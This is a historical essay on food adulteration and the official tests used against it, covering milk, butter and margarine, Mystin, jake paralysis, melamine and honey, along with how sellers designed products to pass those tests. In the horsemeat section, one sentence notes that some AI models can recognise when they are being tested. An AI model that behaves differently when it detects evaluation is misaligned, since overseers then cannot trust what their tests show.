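The provincial rate fell fastest between 1883 and 1886, and London's between 1893 and 1898. Nearly all the national improvement therefore came before the 1901 regulations. Atkins thinks the slight rise in the provinces after 1894 was probably due to better detection.

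He gives several reasons to distrust the figures. Analysts used different limits, so milk judged adulterated in one town might have passed as genuine in another. Shopkeepers cheated their regular customers more than strangers, and an inspector was usually a stranger. Officials also sent samples for full analysis only if they had failed the lactometer test. This screening would have missed milk that a dealer had carefully skimmed and watered, but it would also have raised the adulteration rate among the samples that reached the laboratory.

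A change of inspector could alter the results too. In the second half of 1908, the Metropolitan Borough of Islington recorded more adulteration because a new inspector, Burrell, had started testing informal samples himself. The recorded rate will also fall when officials begin with the worst shops and later sample more widely, even if sellers are no more honest than before.

Islington's health officer made the more basic objection in 1908 that, although detectable adulteration was lower than ever, it was "very doubtful if adulteration is actually less", because dealers had replaced water with separated milk. Figures from another London Medical Officer of Health (1909) fit this suspicion. The share of milk samples found adulterated in that district fell from 21.2 per cent in 1901 to 4.8 per cent in 1909, and over roughly the same years the milk at the City's stations was losing fat.

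Towns with the same tests had very different results, so chemistry alone can't explain them. Salford took more samples per head than any of the 13 other cities that Atkins compared, and its adulteration rate fell from 23.7 per cent in 1879–81 to 3.2 per cent ten years later. There was little testing elsewhere, and officials reported in 1891 that the law was virtually inoperative in 22 counties and 19 of the largest towns. But sampling doesn't explain all of the differences either, since Sheffield took very few samples in 1889–91 and still reported less than half of London's adulteration rate.

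Magistrates weakened the law further. Some would not convict people of their own social standing, and others used their own informal limits. Officials prosecuted 61 per cent of adulteration cases in 1891–92 but only 43 per cent in 1913–14. After 1899 more sellers also escaped by producing a supplier's warranty.

Fines averaged little more than £2, although the law allowed £20. In the London borough of Finsbury, 32 convictions in 1901 brought in under £45 (Finsbury, 1908). A shop that sold 20 gallons of milk a day at 16 pence a gallon could recover a £2 fine in 15 days if a tenth of the milk was water, because the water would earn it 32 pence a day. One seller in Wigton was fined £4 for milk with 10.6 per cent of added water. He had said that he left the lid off the can in the rain, but someone calculated that this would have taken twelve inches of rain in one night.

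The fines were so low that fear of the courts probably caused only part of the improvement. Newspapers also reported prosecutions, customers would pay more for good milk, and the large companies could refuse a farmer's milk after testing it themselves. Inspectors and commercial buyers used the same laboratory methods, but a buyer could punish a bad supplier much more severely by ending the contract.

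The measurement-trap view is right about the fat. Dealers were already trimming milk to the companies' or the analysts' limits before 1901, and the legal limit gave them a fixed target. But buyers were still better off than before 1872, when, Atkins estimates, London milk had typically lost a third of its cream and then received enough water to make up a quarter of the mixture. Milk that started at 3.7 per cent fat would have reached the customer with about 1.85 per cent. In 1910 even the most carefully toned milk had to contain 3.0 per cent.

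## Butter and margarine: a law that made the substitute detectable

Milk analysts could catch a seller who added a lot of water or removed a lot of cream. Butter became a harder problem after Hippolyte Mège Mouriès patented margarine in 1869. Manufacturers melted beef fat, pressed out the softer part, churned it with vegetable oil and milk, and coloured and salted it like butter. Margarine was cheap and wholesome, but dishonest dealers sold it as butter or mixed it into butter.

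Older adulterants had been easy to find. According to Deelstra and colleagues, the Belgian pharmacist F. L. Acar explained in 1848 that melting suspect butter in warm water makes the butter float and any chalk or potato starch sink. Vinegar makes the chalk fizz, and iodine reveals the starch. But margarine melts and floats with the butter. In 1888 Belgium's food laboratories reported that 24 per cent of the butter they had analysed over the previous decade was adulterated, though laboratories tend to receive suspicious samples.

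### What the two numbers measured

Edible fats consist mainly of glycerin joined to fatty acids, which are chains of carbon atoms. In beef fat and most vegetable oils, nearly all the chains are long and do not dissolve in water. Butter also contains a few per cent of short chains, mostly butyric acid, which dissolve in water and evaporate with steam. Nineteenth-century chemists could not identify each fatty acid in a mixture, so they measured the long and short ones as groups.

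Otto Hehner's method, described in Simmons and Mitchell's *Edible fats and oils* (1911), weighs the long fatty acids. The chemist heats about 5 grams of butter fat with alkali for half an hour, which splits it into glycerin and soap, and then adds acid to turn the soap into free fatty acids. The long ones float and set into a cake as the flask cools. The chemist washes the cake with boiling water until almost no more acid comes out, then dries and weighs it. The Hehner number is the weight in grams of these insoluble acids from 100 grams of fat. It averages about 87.5 for butter and is about 95 for olive oil. In 1886 the directors of Belgium's state agricultural laboratories proposed treating butter above 89 as impure, but genuine butter can reach 91.3.

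Emil Reichert's method, which Emerich Meissl modified, measures the short acids. The chemist splits 5 grams of fat in the same way, adds acid and distils the liquid, and the short acids pass over with the steam. The chemist then filters the distillate and adds a standard alkali solution until the dissolved acid is neutralised. The Reichert-Meissl number is the number of millilitres of alkali needed. Deelstra and colleagues give a range of 19 to 34 for pure butter, though rarely below 24, and 5.87 for ordinary margarine.

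If a dealer's butter scores 30, each 1 per cent of margarine blended into it lowers the score by about 0.24. If the legal minimum is 24, the dealer can replace almost a quarter of the butter with margarine and still pass.

As with milk, a higher limit would fail more genuine samples. T. E. Thorpe, who ran Britain's Government Laboratory, published figures for 357 British butters in 1904. They averaged about 28, but 24 of them, nearly 7 per cent, scored below 24. Bengal set a limit of 24 for butter from cow's milk, and the King Institute in Madras found that 25 of its 52 samples fell below that, including one at 14.7.

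### Belgium's search for proof

Belgium's law of 1856 created no official body to prove offences. Within two months the pharmacist Jean Baptiste Depaire persuaded the mayor of Brussels to set up a city laboratory, and others followed. A law of 1890 let the responsible minister regulate food by decree and organise the laboratories. The first decree required dealers to sell margarine under its own name and in cubes. A decree of 1895 banned colouring margarine or selling it on the same premises as butter. These rules made it harder to pass off a whole block of margarine as butter but did little to reveal margarine already mixed into butter.

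The Catholic Party governed from 1884 to 1914 and relied on farmers' votes, so its ministers wanted to protect butter. The interests view explains why they tried so hard, but the test-first view better explains why they got so few convictions.

In 1893 a group of experts agreed on how to classify butter as pure, abnormal or adulterated, but accepted that for a range of results they could not tell whether a sample was adulterated. Two years later Leon Crismer, a professor at the Military Academy, introduced a new test. He dissolved the fat in hot alcohol and noted the temperature at which the solution turned cloudy as it cooled. In a later version of the test, this temperature was 54 to 55°C for butter and 74 to 78°C for margarine.

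Even so, in March 1897, after reviewing all the methods, Crismer told Belgium's food chemists that they could not prove the presence of margarine if it made up less than 35 per cent of the mixture. He expected this to remain true until someone found a substance in margarine that was easy to detect and hard to remove. His figure is close to what the Reichert-Meissl numbers imply for rich butter. The highest-scoring group in Thorpe's table averaged 32.6, and a dealer could replace 32 per cent of such butter with margarine before the mixture's number fell to 24.

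The agriculture minister passed the warning to the justice minister. He also had inspectors take butter samples in every region every two weeks for a year to find out how much genuine butter varied.

### Putting a tracer in margarine

Germany took the approach Crismer had described. A law of June 1897 required margarine to contain 10 per cent sesame oil. To test for the oil, a chemist shakes the fat with strong hydrochloric acid and a solution of furfural, and the mixture turns red if sesame oil is present. A chemist called Camoin had seen an early form of this reaction in 1850, so the law did not depend on a new discovery.

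The tracer made the analysts' work much easier, because they only had to detect sesame oil in the butter, as they detected chicory in coffee. If a dealer replaces 10 per cent of a butter with margarine, a Reichert-Meissl number of 30 falls to 27.6, which is quite normal for butter. But under the German law, the blend would also contain 1 per cent sesame oil. Rules on marking AI-generated content rest on the same idea.

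A simple reaction also suited a country where food control was uneven. Spiekermann (2011) writes in *Redefining food* that Prussia and other northern German states had no efficient system of food control before 1900. The tracer made the chemist's work easier, but someone still had to collect butter samples for testing.

In Belgium an official commission considered phenolphthalein as a tracer. This chemical turns pink in alkali but is also a laxative, and the members rejected it by seven votes to three, with three abstentions. The law of May 1900 required a tracer without naming one, and a decree in October specified 5 per cent sesame oil and 0.5 per cent potato flour. According to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Islington* (1908), Denmark, Sweden and the Australian state of Victoria had required sesame oil since 1905, while Hungary used a dye.

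Sesame oil met Crismer's first condition better than his second. Simmons and Mitchell report that animal charcoal removes the substance that causes the red colour, and that prolonged heating over boiling water also stops the oil from reacting. The potato flour was probably even easier to remove, because starch sinks when the fat melts. A cheat could also avoid the tracer by using untreated beef fat or lard, or margarine from a country that did not require one. The tracer was therefore most useful against dealers who bought legal margarine and mixed it straight into butter.

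Imports were the obvious gap in the law. The Belgian chemist Jules Wauters warned in 1898 that without an international agreement people would go on adding margarine to butter. Dutch manufacturers such as Samuel van den Bergh resisted any tracer, and Dutch delegates opposed sesame oil at international dairy congresses in 1903, 1905 and 1907.

From 1901 Belgian inspectors used the Reichert-Meissl method to test all butter crossing the Dutch border. In 1904, 60 per cent of it scored below 25, while butter sampled where it was made averaged between 30 and 32. This suggests large-scale fraud, but Dutch chemists testified for the importers, and the courts acquitted most of the accused because it was uncertain how low pure butter could score.

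There seems to be no good count of blended butter before and after the tracer laws, so their effect on fraud is uncertain. Other countries adopted similar laws, which suggests that officials thought them useful. But Belgium kept revising its limits for butter fat, so the tracer probably hadn't solved the problem. Deelstra and colleagues note that the idea of using markers to detect margarine in butter was eventually rejected, although some vodka makers now add traces of sugars to identify their brands.

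### Coconut oil and the Belgian limits

The Belgian law of 1900 also banned the sale of "abnormal" butter, whether or not anyone could prove it was adulterated. The decree listed six measurements, and butter was abnormal if at least two fell outside the limits. Unlike Britain's presumptive limits for milk, the ban applied to genuine butter too.

Wauters called this unjust, because the national sampling had found normal cows whose butter had very low Reichert-Meissl numbers. He cited a case in Ghent in which Professor Frédéric Swarts, appearing for the defence, told the court that science could not show that the butter was adulterated. The judges acquitted the defendants.

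The limits lasted four years. The table shows when a measurement counted as abnormal.

| Measurement | Decree of 1900 | Decree of 1904 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reichert-Meissl number** | Below 25 | Below 28 |
| **Hehner number** | Above 89.5 | Above 88.5 |
| **Köttstorfer number** (milligrams of alkali needed to split 1 gram of fat) | Below 221 | Below 222 |
| **Specific gravity at 100°C** | Below 0.864 | Below 0.865 |
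| **Refractive index at 40°C** (how strongly the fat bends light) | Above 1.4565 | Above 1.4552 |
| **Crismer's temperature** | Above 59°C | Above 57°C |
| **Butter was abnormal if** | Any two were abnormal | The Reichert-Meissl number and one other were abnormal |

Coconut oil was one reason for the change. Margarine makers had begun to use it, and some of its fatty acids are short enough to raise the Reichert-Meissl number. One chemist measured 7.6 for the oil, and Wauters measured 11.4. On Wauters's figure, a dealer whose butter scored 30 could mix in coconut oil until it made up 27 per cent of the blend before the number fell to the 1900 limit of 25, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary margarine.

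Coconut oil may have helped at least as much with the other measurements. Beef fat lowers the Köttstorfer number because its fatty acids are long, while the shorter acids in coconut oil raise it. A dealer could therefore mix the two fats to keep the number close to butter's. The 1900 decree did not class butter as abnormal on one low score alone.

Chemists had a way to detect coconut oil within months of the decree. Many of the oil's fatty acids evaporate with steam but do not dissolve in water, so the Reichert-Meissl method leaves them out. Wauters measured them separately in January 1901 and got 15.4 for coconut oil and less than 1 for pure butter. A blend with 25 per cent coconut oil scored 24.2 on the Reichert-Meissl test, but 5.0 on Wauters's test, several times the score of butter. In 1904 Eduard Polenske published the method that now carries his name.

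Belgium passed another butter law in August 1903, but the decree that followed kept nearly the same figures. The decree of November 1904 tightened them but did not include Polenske's test. The new Reichert-Meissl limit of 28 was very strict. In Thorpe's table, 154 of the 357 British butters, or 43 per cent, belong to groups that on average fail both this limit and the new Hehner limit. Under the 1900 limits for the same two measurements, 24 of the butters would have failed. Belgian butter may have scored higher than British butter, but Wauters had put the Reichert-Meissl value of pure butter at only 26 to 28.

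The Belgian record gives some support to the measurement-trap view, since within a few months of the limits' adoption chemists had shown that coconut oil could defeat them. But margarine makers also had an ordinary reason to use coconut oil, which melts at a convenient temperature. Adding butyric acid is a clearer case of cheating. Simmons and Mitchell say that makers added it to margarine supposedly for flavour, but probably often so that dealers could mix the margarine into butter undetected. About 0.4 grams in 100 grams of blended fat would hide the effect of 10 per cent margarine on the Reichert-Meissl number.

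### Britain chooses inspection

The UK Parliament's *Margarine Act, 1887* relied on labels. Boxes had to carry the word "Margarine" in capitals at least three-quarters of an inch high, and shop wrappers needed quarter-inch letters. An Act of 1899 also limited the butterfat in margarine to 10 per cent. To enforce the limit, the public analysts and the Government Laboratory, who had argued for years about milk, agreed on a way to calculate butterfat from the Reichert-Meissl number, using Rudolf Wollny's modified version of the test. The highest number allowed was 4, and 7.1 indicated 20 per cent butterfat.

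Fats like coconut oil could also distort the results of this test. A table in the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Wandsworth* includes a sample that scored 7.09 but contained no more than 2 per cent butterfat. Its Polenske number was 9.8, far above the usual range for butter, which suggests that coconut oil or a similar fat had raised the first score.

Britain quickly adopted a limit for water in butter. In April 1902, according to Hansard (1902), the government announced that from May any butter with more than 16 per cent water would be presumed not genuine. Analysts could measure water by drying a sample, and makers had some control over how much they left in. The limit for fat was harder to settle. *British Food Journal Volume 5 Issue 12 1903* (1903) welcomed the final report of the official butter committee, which proposed a minimum score of 24 for butter and a compulsory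 10 per cent of sesame oil, a recognisable oil, in margarine. The committee also wanted international co-operation. In 1906, according to Hansard (1906), the MP Edward Barry asked the government to require a tracer such as sesame oil or starch, but the government left the matter to a new Select Committee.

The Butter and Margarine Act of 1907 included neither the tracer nor the minimum score. Sir Edward Strachey, who introduced the Bill, did not explain why in his opening speech, but Thorpe's low-scoring butters may be why the score was left out. He said that one creamery had been offered a supposedly undetectable method of adulteration that would earn it another £5,000 a year, and that another had made £5,650 in 15 months by adding "lardine" to butter (Hansard (1907)). A tracer in margarine might not have revealed the lardine.

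Strachey's Bill aimed to stop adulteration at the factory. It required butter factories to register and to be physically separate from margarine factories. Inspectors could enter, and makers of butter substitutes had to record where they sent their goods. The Act, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, also covered any oil or fat found in a butter factory that could be used to adulterate butter. The law presumed that the occupier intended to use it that way unless the occupier proved otherwise, so an inspector who found a barrel of lard no longer had to prove that any of it was in the butter. The excise had used much the same approach when its officers searched for roasted peas.

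British inspectors could not search foreign factories, so the Bill required importers to prove their butter genuine if the government chemist certified against it. Much still depended on the laboratory for imported butter. Hansard's *Butter and Margarine Bill* shows that, at a later stage, MPs argued mostly about "milk-blended butter", which had milk forced into it and could legally contain 24 per cent water. Chemists could easily measure that water, but MPs disagreed about whether to allow the product's sale and under what name.

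In 1908 Islington's health officer wrote that Britain protected butter buyers less than the other countries he had looked at, and that butter fraud was as bad as in 1896 or worse. But he compared the countries' laws, not how much fraud each had, and the 1907 Act was still very new.

### A better test for butter fat

In 1952 A. T. James and A. J. P. Martin separated the volatile fatty acids by gas chromatography, which sends a vapour through a tube whose contents slow some substances more than others. Official British food laboratories adopted the technique for routine tests on butterfat 16 years later. A British Standard for the older methods appeared as late as 1976 and remained in force until 2009.

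Gas chromatography can measure butyric acid itself, but the amount in genuine butterfat still varies. Deelstra and colleagues cite a range of 3.2 to 4 per cent, with an average of 3.6. A blend made with average butterfat can contain about 11 per cent of a fat with no butyric acid before it falls below the range, and one made with the richest butterfat can contain 20 per cent. Chemists can also detect vegetable oil by looking for certain plant sterols that butterfat lacks, but this test does not reveal added beef fat.

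## How sellers learned to pass the official tests

Margarine makers added butyric acid to raise the number that analysts used to tell margarine from butter. Makers of milk preservatives, ginger extract, milk powder and honey also designed products around official tests. According to the measurement-trap view, this will happen with any test that people profit from passing. The damage depends on how long the test works before sellers learn to pass it, what they do to pass it, and how soon officials find a better one.

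### A preservative that the usual test missed

In 1901 the Central Chamber of Agriculture asked British dairy farmers and traders about preservatives, and 18 per cent of those who replied used formalin, a solution of formaldehyde. Formalin was cheap and delayed souring, but it was toxic. It also killed only some of the bacteria, so old milk could pass as fresh.

The chemist Otto Hehner devised a test for formaldehyde in milk. Analysts poured the milk gently onto strong sulphuric acid containing a trace of iron, and if formaldehyde was present, a violet ring appeared where the two liquids met.

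A preservative called Mystin got round this. According to *British Food Journal Volume 14 Issue 3 1912* (1912), its advertisements promised that "its presence cannot be detected by analysis", and farmers and milk sellers received free samples with a circular. Atkins gives the recipe: 0.30 per cent formaldehyde, 9.85 per cent sodium nitrite to defeat Hehner's test, and peppermint essence to cover the smell. Mystin therefore contained over thirty times as much sodium nitrite, itself a drug, as formaldehyde.

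In February 1912 an MP asked whether the rules allowed Mystin. John Burns, the responsible minister, replied that he had drafted regulations to ban adding any preservative to milk, and that sodium nitrite had "a powerful physiological action" (Hansard (1912)). The ban took effect in October. That year a government chemist, G. W. Monier-Williams, also published analyses of several branded preservatives and ways to detect them. An analyst who knew that Mystin contained nitrite could test for that instead.

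In one year under the ban, Westminster's analysts found no preservative in 908 samples of milk, though they found some in 25 of 76 samples of cream. In Islington in 1899, 27 per cent of the milk contained boric acid, another preservative. These figures come from different boroughs, and Westminster's analysts could have missed preservatives they didn't know how to detect. Still, Mystin seems to have been used only briefly, which fits the test-first view's prediction that chemists would keep up with sellers.

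### Ginger extract and the weight of its solids

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned alcoholic drinks but not alcoholic medicines. One of these medicines was Jamaica ginger extract, or "jake", a stomach remedy that was about 70 per cent alcohol and came in two-ounce bottles. The Prohibition Bureau allowed the official extract because it contained enough ginger resin to taste unpleasant (Parascandola, 1995, *The Public Health Service and Jamaica Ginger Paralysis in the 1930s*).

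Inspectors tested jake by weighing its solids, which were easier to measure than its unpleasantness. *Jake Leg* (Baum, 2003) reports that agents sometimes took jake off the shelves, boiled away the alcohol and weighed what was left. The official standard was 4 per cent solids, and the Treasury later ordered that figure doubled. But the agents did not examine the solids thoroughly, so bootleggers replaced most of the ginger with molasses, glycerin or castor oil. Castor oil worked best because it stayed in the pan with the ginger, but it also floated to the top of the bottle, where a buyer might notice it.

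In 1929 two Boston bootleggers, Harry Gross and Max Reisman, went looking for something better. Gross tried ethylene glycol and complained to his supplier that it evaporated too fast. The supplier sent diethylene glycol, which has a higher boiling point, but Gross rejected that too. He was apparently boiling each candidate as a federal agent would. (Diethylene glycol was later the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. Gross's customers escaped it because it would have failed the official test.)

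The supplier next suggested Lindol (tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate), a plasticizer that keeps synthetic materials from becoming brittle. It had no taste or smell, dissolved in alcohol and did not boil off. Gross and Reisman asked twice whether it was toxic, and in January 1930 the manufacturer answered that it was harmless. They bought 135 gallons, enough to put a little under a millilitre in each of 640,000 bottles.

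Within weeks, men across the South and Midwest found they could not move their feet. To find the cause, two government scientists tested 13 samples of ginger extract for phenols, a class of chemicals that the plasticizer releases when it breaks down (Smith and Elvove, 1930, *Pharmacological and Chemical Studies of the Cause of So-Called Ginger Paralysis*). The test was positive for all five samples that had almost certainly or probably paralysed someone, and negative for the two that were almost certainly harmless.

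They also gave the extract to animals. It killed rabbits, but monkeys could drink large amounts with almost no effect, so even a bootlegger who had first tested it on monkeys might have thought it safe. Calves reacted more like people. About a month after their first dose, two calves given either suspect ginger or ginger mixed with the plasticizer had weak hind legs, while one given harmless ginger was normal.

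Nobody knows how many people the extract paralysed. The Evening Star's *"Jake" Paralysis* (1931) reported two doctors' estimate of about 15,000, and a victims' association claimed 35,000 members. National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* gives 50,000 to 100,000. *Jamaica ginger paralysis* (1978), for which researchers interviewed 11 survivors, concluded that the poison had damaged the spinal cord.

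The 1906 Act did not require anyone to test a medicine for safety, so the food and drug charge against Gross and Reisman was that their extract differed from the official standard for ginger. They pleaded guilty to this and to breaking the Prohibition laws, but blamed a supplier in New York. Each received a $1,000 fine and a suspended prison sentence. Gross went to prison only after the FDA gathered evidence that he had mixed the extract himself.

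### Counting nitrogen instead of protein

The solids test was crude, but sellers have also beaten a respectable laboratory method. The Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl published this method of measuring protein in 1883, and it is still an official method for food. As *Protein Determination* describes it, an analyst heats the sample, releases its nitrogen into strong acid, neutralises the acid, measures the nitrogen by titration and multiplies the result by a fixed factor to get the protein content. The general factor is 6.25, because food proteins are on average about 16 per cent nitrogen. For milk, *Amino Acid Composition of Milk from Cow, Sheep and Goat* uses the milk factor of 6.38.

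The calculation assumes that all the nitrogen comes from protein. Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it counts as roughly 4.2 grams of milk protein (0.666 × 6.38).

If a dealer adds 25 kilograms of water to 100 kilograms of milk with 3.2 per cent protein, the protein falls to 2.56 per cent. Bringing it back to 3.2 per cent would take 800 grams of protein, but less than 200 grams of melamine produces the same test reading.

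Chinese feed makers had used this trick for years. In 2007, pet food containing melamine killed at least 1,000 cats and dogs in the United States, and investigators traced the chemical to Chinese wheat flour. *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council, adds that regulation had increased the temptation to cheat. Thirteen Chinese babies had died in a 2004 scandal over infant formula made of starch and sugar, and the government responded with strict nutrition requirements. Real protein was expensive, so producers looked for a cheaper way to appear to meet the requirements.

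People at milk-collecting stations watered raw milk and added melamine, and 22 manufacturers sold infant formula that contained it. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports 294,000 cases of illness, mostly kidney and urinary stones, and six deaths. IRGC puts the number of children who went to hospital at 51,900. One study analysed 40 packets of powder from the worst-affected brand, Sanlu, collected at random from children's homes, and found melamine in 93 per cent of them, with a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram. That is enough to make 100 grams of powder appear to contain about 0.8 grams more protein than it does. Babies who drank it took in roughly 40 to 120 times the amount experts consider tolerable.

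Better tests would not have solved the whole problem. Sanlu had complaints from parents by December 2007 and found melamine in its own products in June 2008, but it told the local government only in August, and the public learned of it in September. IRGC cites press reports that the Chinese government had ordered officials to suppress bad news during the Beijing Olympics that August. Someone who holds the interests view would look for this kind of explanation.

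One extra step can separate protein from other nitrogen. The chemist adds trichloroacetic acid to clump the proteins together, filters them out, and measures the nitrogen in the solids and the liquid separately. Melamine stays mostly in the liquid. But the law made it hard to switch methods. In *Melamine analysis at the forefront*, from the American Oil Chemists' Society, the standards official Markus Lipp pointed out that national and international rules on protein in trade named specific methods, generally Kjeldahl's. Replacing Kjeldahl's method would therefore mean rewriting every rule that mentions it.

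Governments moved faster on melamine itself. AP's *UN Food Safety Meeting Sets Melamine Limit* reported that around 130 countries agreed in July 2010 on the first global limits, 1 milligram per kilogram in infant formula and 2.5 in other food. The limits allow for accidental traces from packaging and pesticides, which can be below 1 milligram. Adding so little would not help a seller cheat, because 1 milligram per kilogram raises the apparent protein by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Similarly, the Institute of Food Technologists' *Preventing the adulteration of food protein* says that melamine would have to make up 10 per cent of a wheat gluten product to halve its cost.

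A limit on melamine does not stop sellers from using other chemicals, however. Urea is also rich in nitrogen, and *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* notes that people have added it to milk for the same reason. According to Nutritional Outlook, makers of protein powders can raise the reading with cheap amino acids or related compounds such as taurine and creatine, though some may do so by accident because they do not know what the test measures.

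### Sugar in honey and apple juice

Milk should contain almost no melamine, so finding a lot of it proves that the milk was adulterated. Honey is already mostly sugar, so a chemist who suspects added syrup has to show that some of the sugar came from another source.

One way to detect corn syrup in honey is to measure the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. About 1 carbon atom in 90 is carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than carbon-12. Maize and sugar cane take in carbon dioxide by a different chemical route from most plants and end up with slightly more carbon-13. Bees get their nectar mainly from plants that use the more common route. Laboratories express the ratio as a difference from a reference material, in parts per thousand. Honey is typically near −25 and corn syrup near −10, so honey with 20 per cent corn syrup would measure about −22.

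The carbon isotope ratio varies by a few units among genuine honeys, so a small addition of syrup could go unnoticed. Chemists therefore extract the honey's own protein and compare its ratio with that of the whole honey. The two should be nearly the same in pure honey, but added syrup changes the ratio of the sugar and not that of the protein. A gap of one unit, the usual limit for calling a honey adulterated, corresponds to about 7 per cent corn or cane syrup.

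The test is poor at detecting syrups made from sugar beet and rice. These plants take in carbon in the same way as most flowers, so their syrups have nearly the same ratio as honey. A dealer who switches from corn syrup to rice syrup can add much more syrup and still pass the test.

Apple trees use the same route as beet, so juice makers had the same opportunity. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the American baby food company Beech-Nut sold "100 per cent" apple juice made from a cheap concentrate that was largely sugar syrup and flavouring. Its research director had warned managers about the concentrate, but they kept buying it. A private investigator hired by a trade association of apple processors exposed the supplier by following deliveries and searching the rubbish. In 1987 Beech-Nut pleaded guilty to 215 criminal counts and agreed to a $2 million fine. This fits the interests view well,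 since honest processors were losing business and paid to find out why.

In 2023 the European Commission's research centre reported that it suspected added syrup in 147 of 320 consignments (46 per cent) of honey imported into the EU. The laboratory combined several methods, partly because syrups made from rice, wheat and beet had largely replaced the ones that the carbon test detects. The suspected share was only 14 per cent in an earlier EU survey, but that survey used different methods, so better detection may explain part of the rise. The 147 suspected cases also can't all be treated as provable offences, for the reasons that Defra's group gave about markers such as mannose.

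The EU amended its honey law in 2024 and instructed the Commission to set methods for detecting adulteration. The amendment's labelling rules, which require packers to name the countries of origin, have applied since June 2026. The Commission has a later deadline for the methods. Until it sets them, national authorities must use internationally recognised ones where possible.

### What made a test easy to beat

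The ginger, milk and honey tests all measured proxies: solids for ginger, nitrogen for protein and carbon-13 for foreign sugar. Each time, sellers found a substance that changed the food without changing the reading. Knowing the test in advance also helped them. Gross needed only a pan and a scale to find out whether his jake would pass inspection. Often a single result decided whether the food passed. An agent who had smelled or tasted the solids might have noticed that they were not ginger.

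Keeping the test method secret is not much of a remedy, because a defendant's chemist has to be able to repeat the test. Officials can more easily hide when they will take a sample and what else they will measure.

Extra measurements make cheating harder if they are independent. Dairies test milk for its freezing point and fatty acid pattern as well as its protein, according to Prepared Foods. Watered milk freezes closer to 0°C, so a dealer who adds nitrogen to pass the protein test must still correct the freezing point without changing the fatty acid pattern. The number of tests matters less than whether one additive can satisfy several of them, as coconut oil did with Belgium's six measurements for butter.

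Dairies also use infrared light to screen many samples quickly. An untargeted version of this test compares the whole pattern of light a sample absorbs with the patterns of genuine milk. It can flag an additive that nobody anticipated, though it may not identify it. Milk with an unusual pattern should therefore go to a laboratory for further testing, because the pattern alone is weak evidence for a conviction.

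These tests help only if someone runs them. In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that 10 of 27 beefburger products contained horse DNA. Horse made up 29 per cent of the meat in one burger sold by Tesco. The sellers had not needed to outwit a test, because few authorities or retailers were checking beef for horse. Suitable tests already existed. The *Journal of Milk and Food Technology* (1951) had carried an article on detecting horse meat with a precipitin test, in which a prepared serum turns cloudy if it meets horse protein, and by 2013 laboratories could also test for DNA. When EU governments checked beef products that spring, just under 5 per cent of about 4,100 tests found horse DNA. Surprise sampling works well on burgers, but some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

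The tests also lasted for very different lengths of time. Belgium's butter limits of 1900 ran into problems within months, while Kjeldahl's method was more than 120 years old when melamine killed the American pets. The method had worked for less time than that, since feed makers had been cheating for years before anyone outside the trade noticed. Even so, it was useful for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a test soon becomes worthless once it is official.

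A test that some sellers can pass dishonestly may still stop cruder frauds. Atkins reports that by the end of the 1880s bread, beer and tea in Britain were almost free of adulteration, and that even milk toned down to the legal limit was better than what Londoners had drunk before 1872. With the carbon test in use, sellers could no longer simply pour corn syrup into honey. Formula made of starch and sugar would fail Kjeldahl's test.

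That defence works better for fraud than for safety, because the trick that passes the test can be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Sellers had used castor oil to get ginger extract past inspectors without causing any known epidemic, but its replacement paralysed thousands. China's requirements for infant formula were meant to prevent a repeat of the 13 deaths in the 2004 scandal. The melamine used to pass the tests killed fewer children, but it put 51,900 in hospital.

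## Food rules that did not match the instruments: zero limits and claims no test can check

The sellers of jake and melamine milk each changed a product until it passed the official test. A rule and its test can also fail to match when nobody cheats. In the United States, a ban on cancer-causing additives came to cover traces that no chemist could have detected when Congress passed it. Other food laws depend on facts that no instrument can detect in the finished product, such as whether the sugar in a biscuit came from a genetically modified beet.

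### A ban at any dose

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that a food additive was safe before selling it. Representative James Delaney added a clause that stopped the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, however little of it the food contained. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, recounts that the FDA's parent department opposed the clause at first, then accepted a version that left the agency to interpret the animal tests. (Merrill had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s and took part in some of the later decisions.)

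Few people expected the clause to matter much. In 1957 W. C. Hueper, a government cancer scientist, listed only four direct additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as possible causes of cancer. By 1988 the FDA had used the clause to refuse a substance only four times.

But chemists were getting much better at finding small amounts. Until 1955, an analyst who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide in food usually reported none. New kinds of chromatography then made the tests more than a thousand times as sensitive, lowering the detection limit to about 50 parts per trillion. Between 1980 and 1982, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals in a survey of 120 foods. Merrill estimates that chemists using 1955 methods would probably have missed 39 of them.

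As a result, the clause covered more substances, because the legal definition of a food additive includes chemicals that get into food indirectly, for example from packaging. A wrapper chemical that nobody could detect in food in 1958 could count as an additive once somebody detected it there. Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. Of about 200 chemicals that the National Cancer Institute tested over eight years, 60 per cent caused cancer in animals, though the share may be that high because researchers chose chemicals they suspected.

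### "No residue" and the approved test

Congress first amended the rule in 1962, adding an exception for drugs given to farm animals. Farmers were using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster and caused cancer in laboratory animals. The exception allowed such drugs if an FDA-approved test found no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. A drug's legality therefore depended on what the approved test could detect.

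According to a food industry paper that Merrill cites, tests for DES could detect 100 parts per billion in 1958 and 1 part per billion or less by 1979. Suppose a steer's liver contains 20 parts per billion. The residue is legal under the 1958 test, which can't detect it, but becomes illegal once the FDA approves the 1979 test, which easily can. The drug's maker could recommend a smaller dose that left only 0.5 parts per billion, but that liver would fail too when a new test could detect parts per trillion.

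The exception therefore gave drug companies a reason to prefer insensitive tests. It also meant they could not predict how long an approval would last. In 1987, after 14 years of proposals and litigation, the FDA settled how sensitive a test had to be. The company must use animal studies to estimate the concentration at which a lifetime of eating the residue would add no more than one in a million to a person's risk of cancer. Its test must detect the residue at that concentration.

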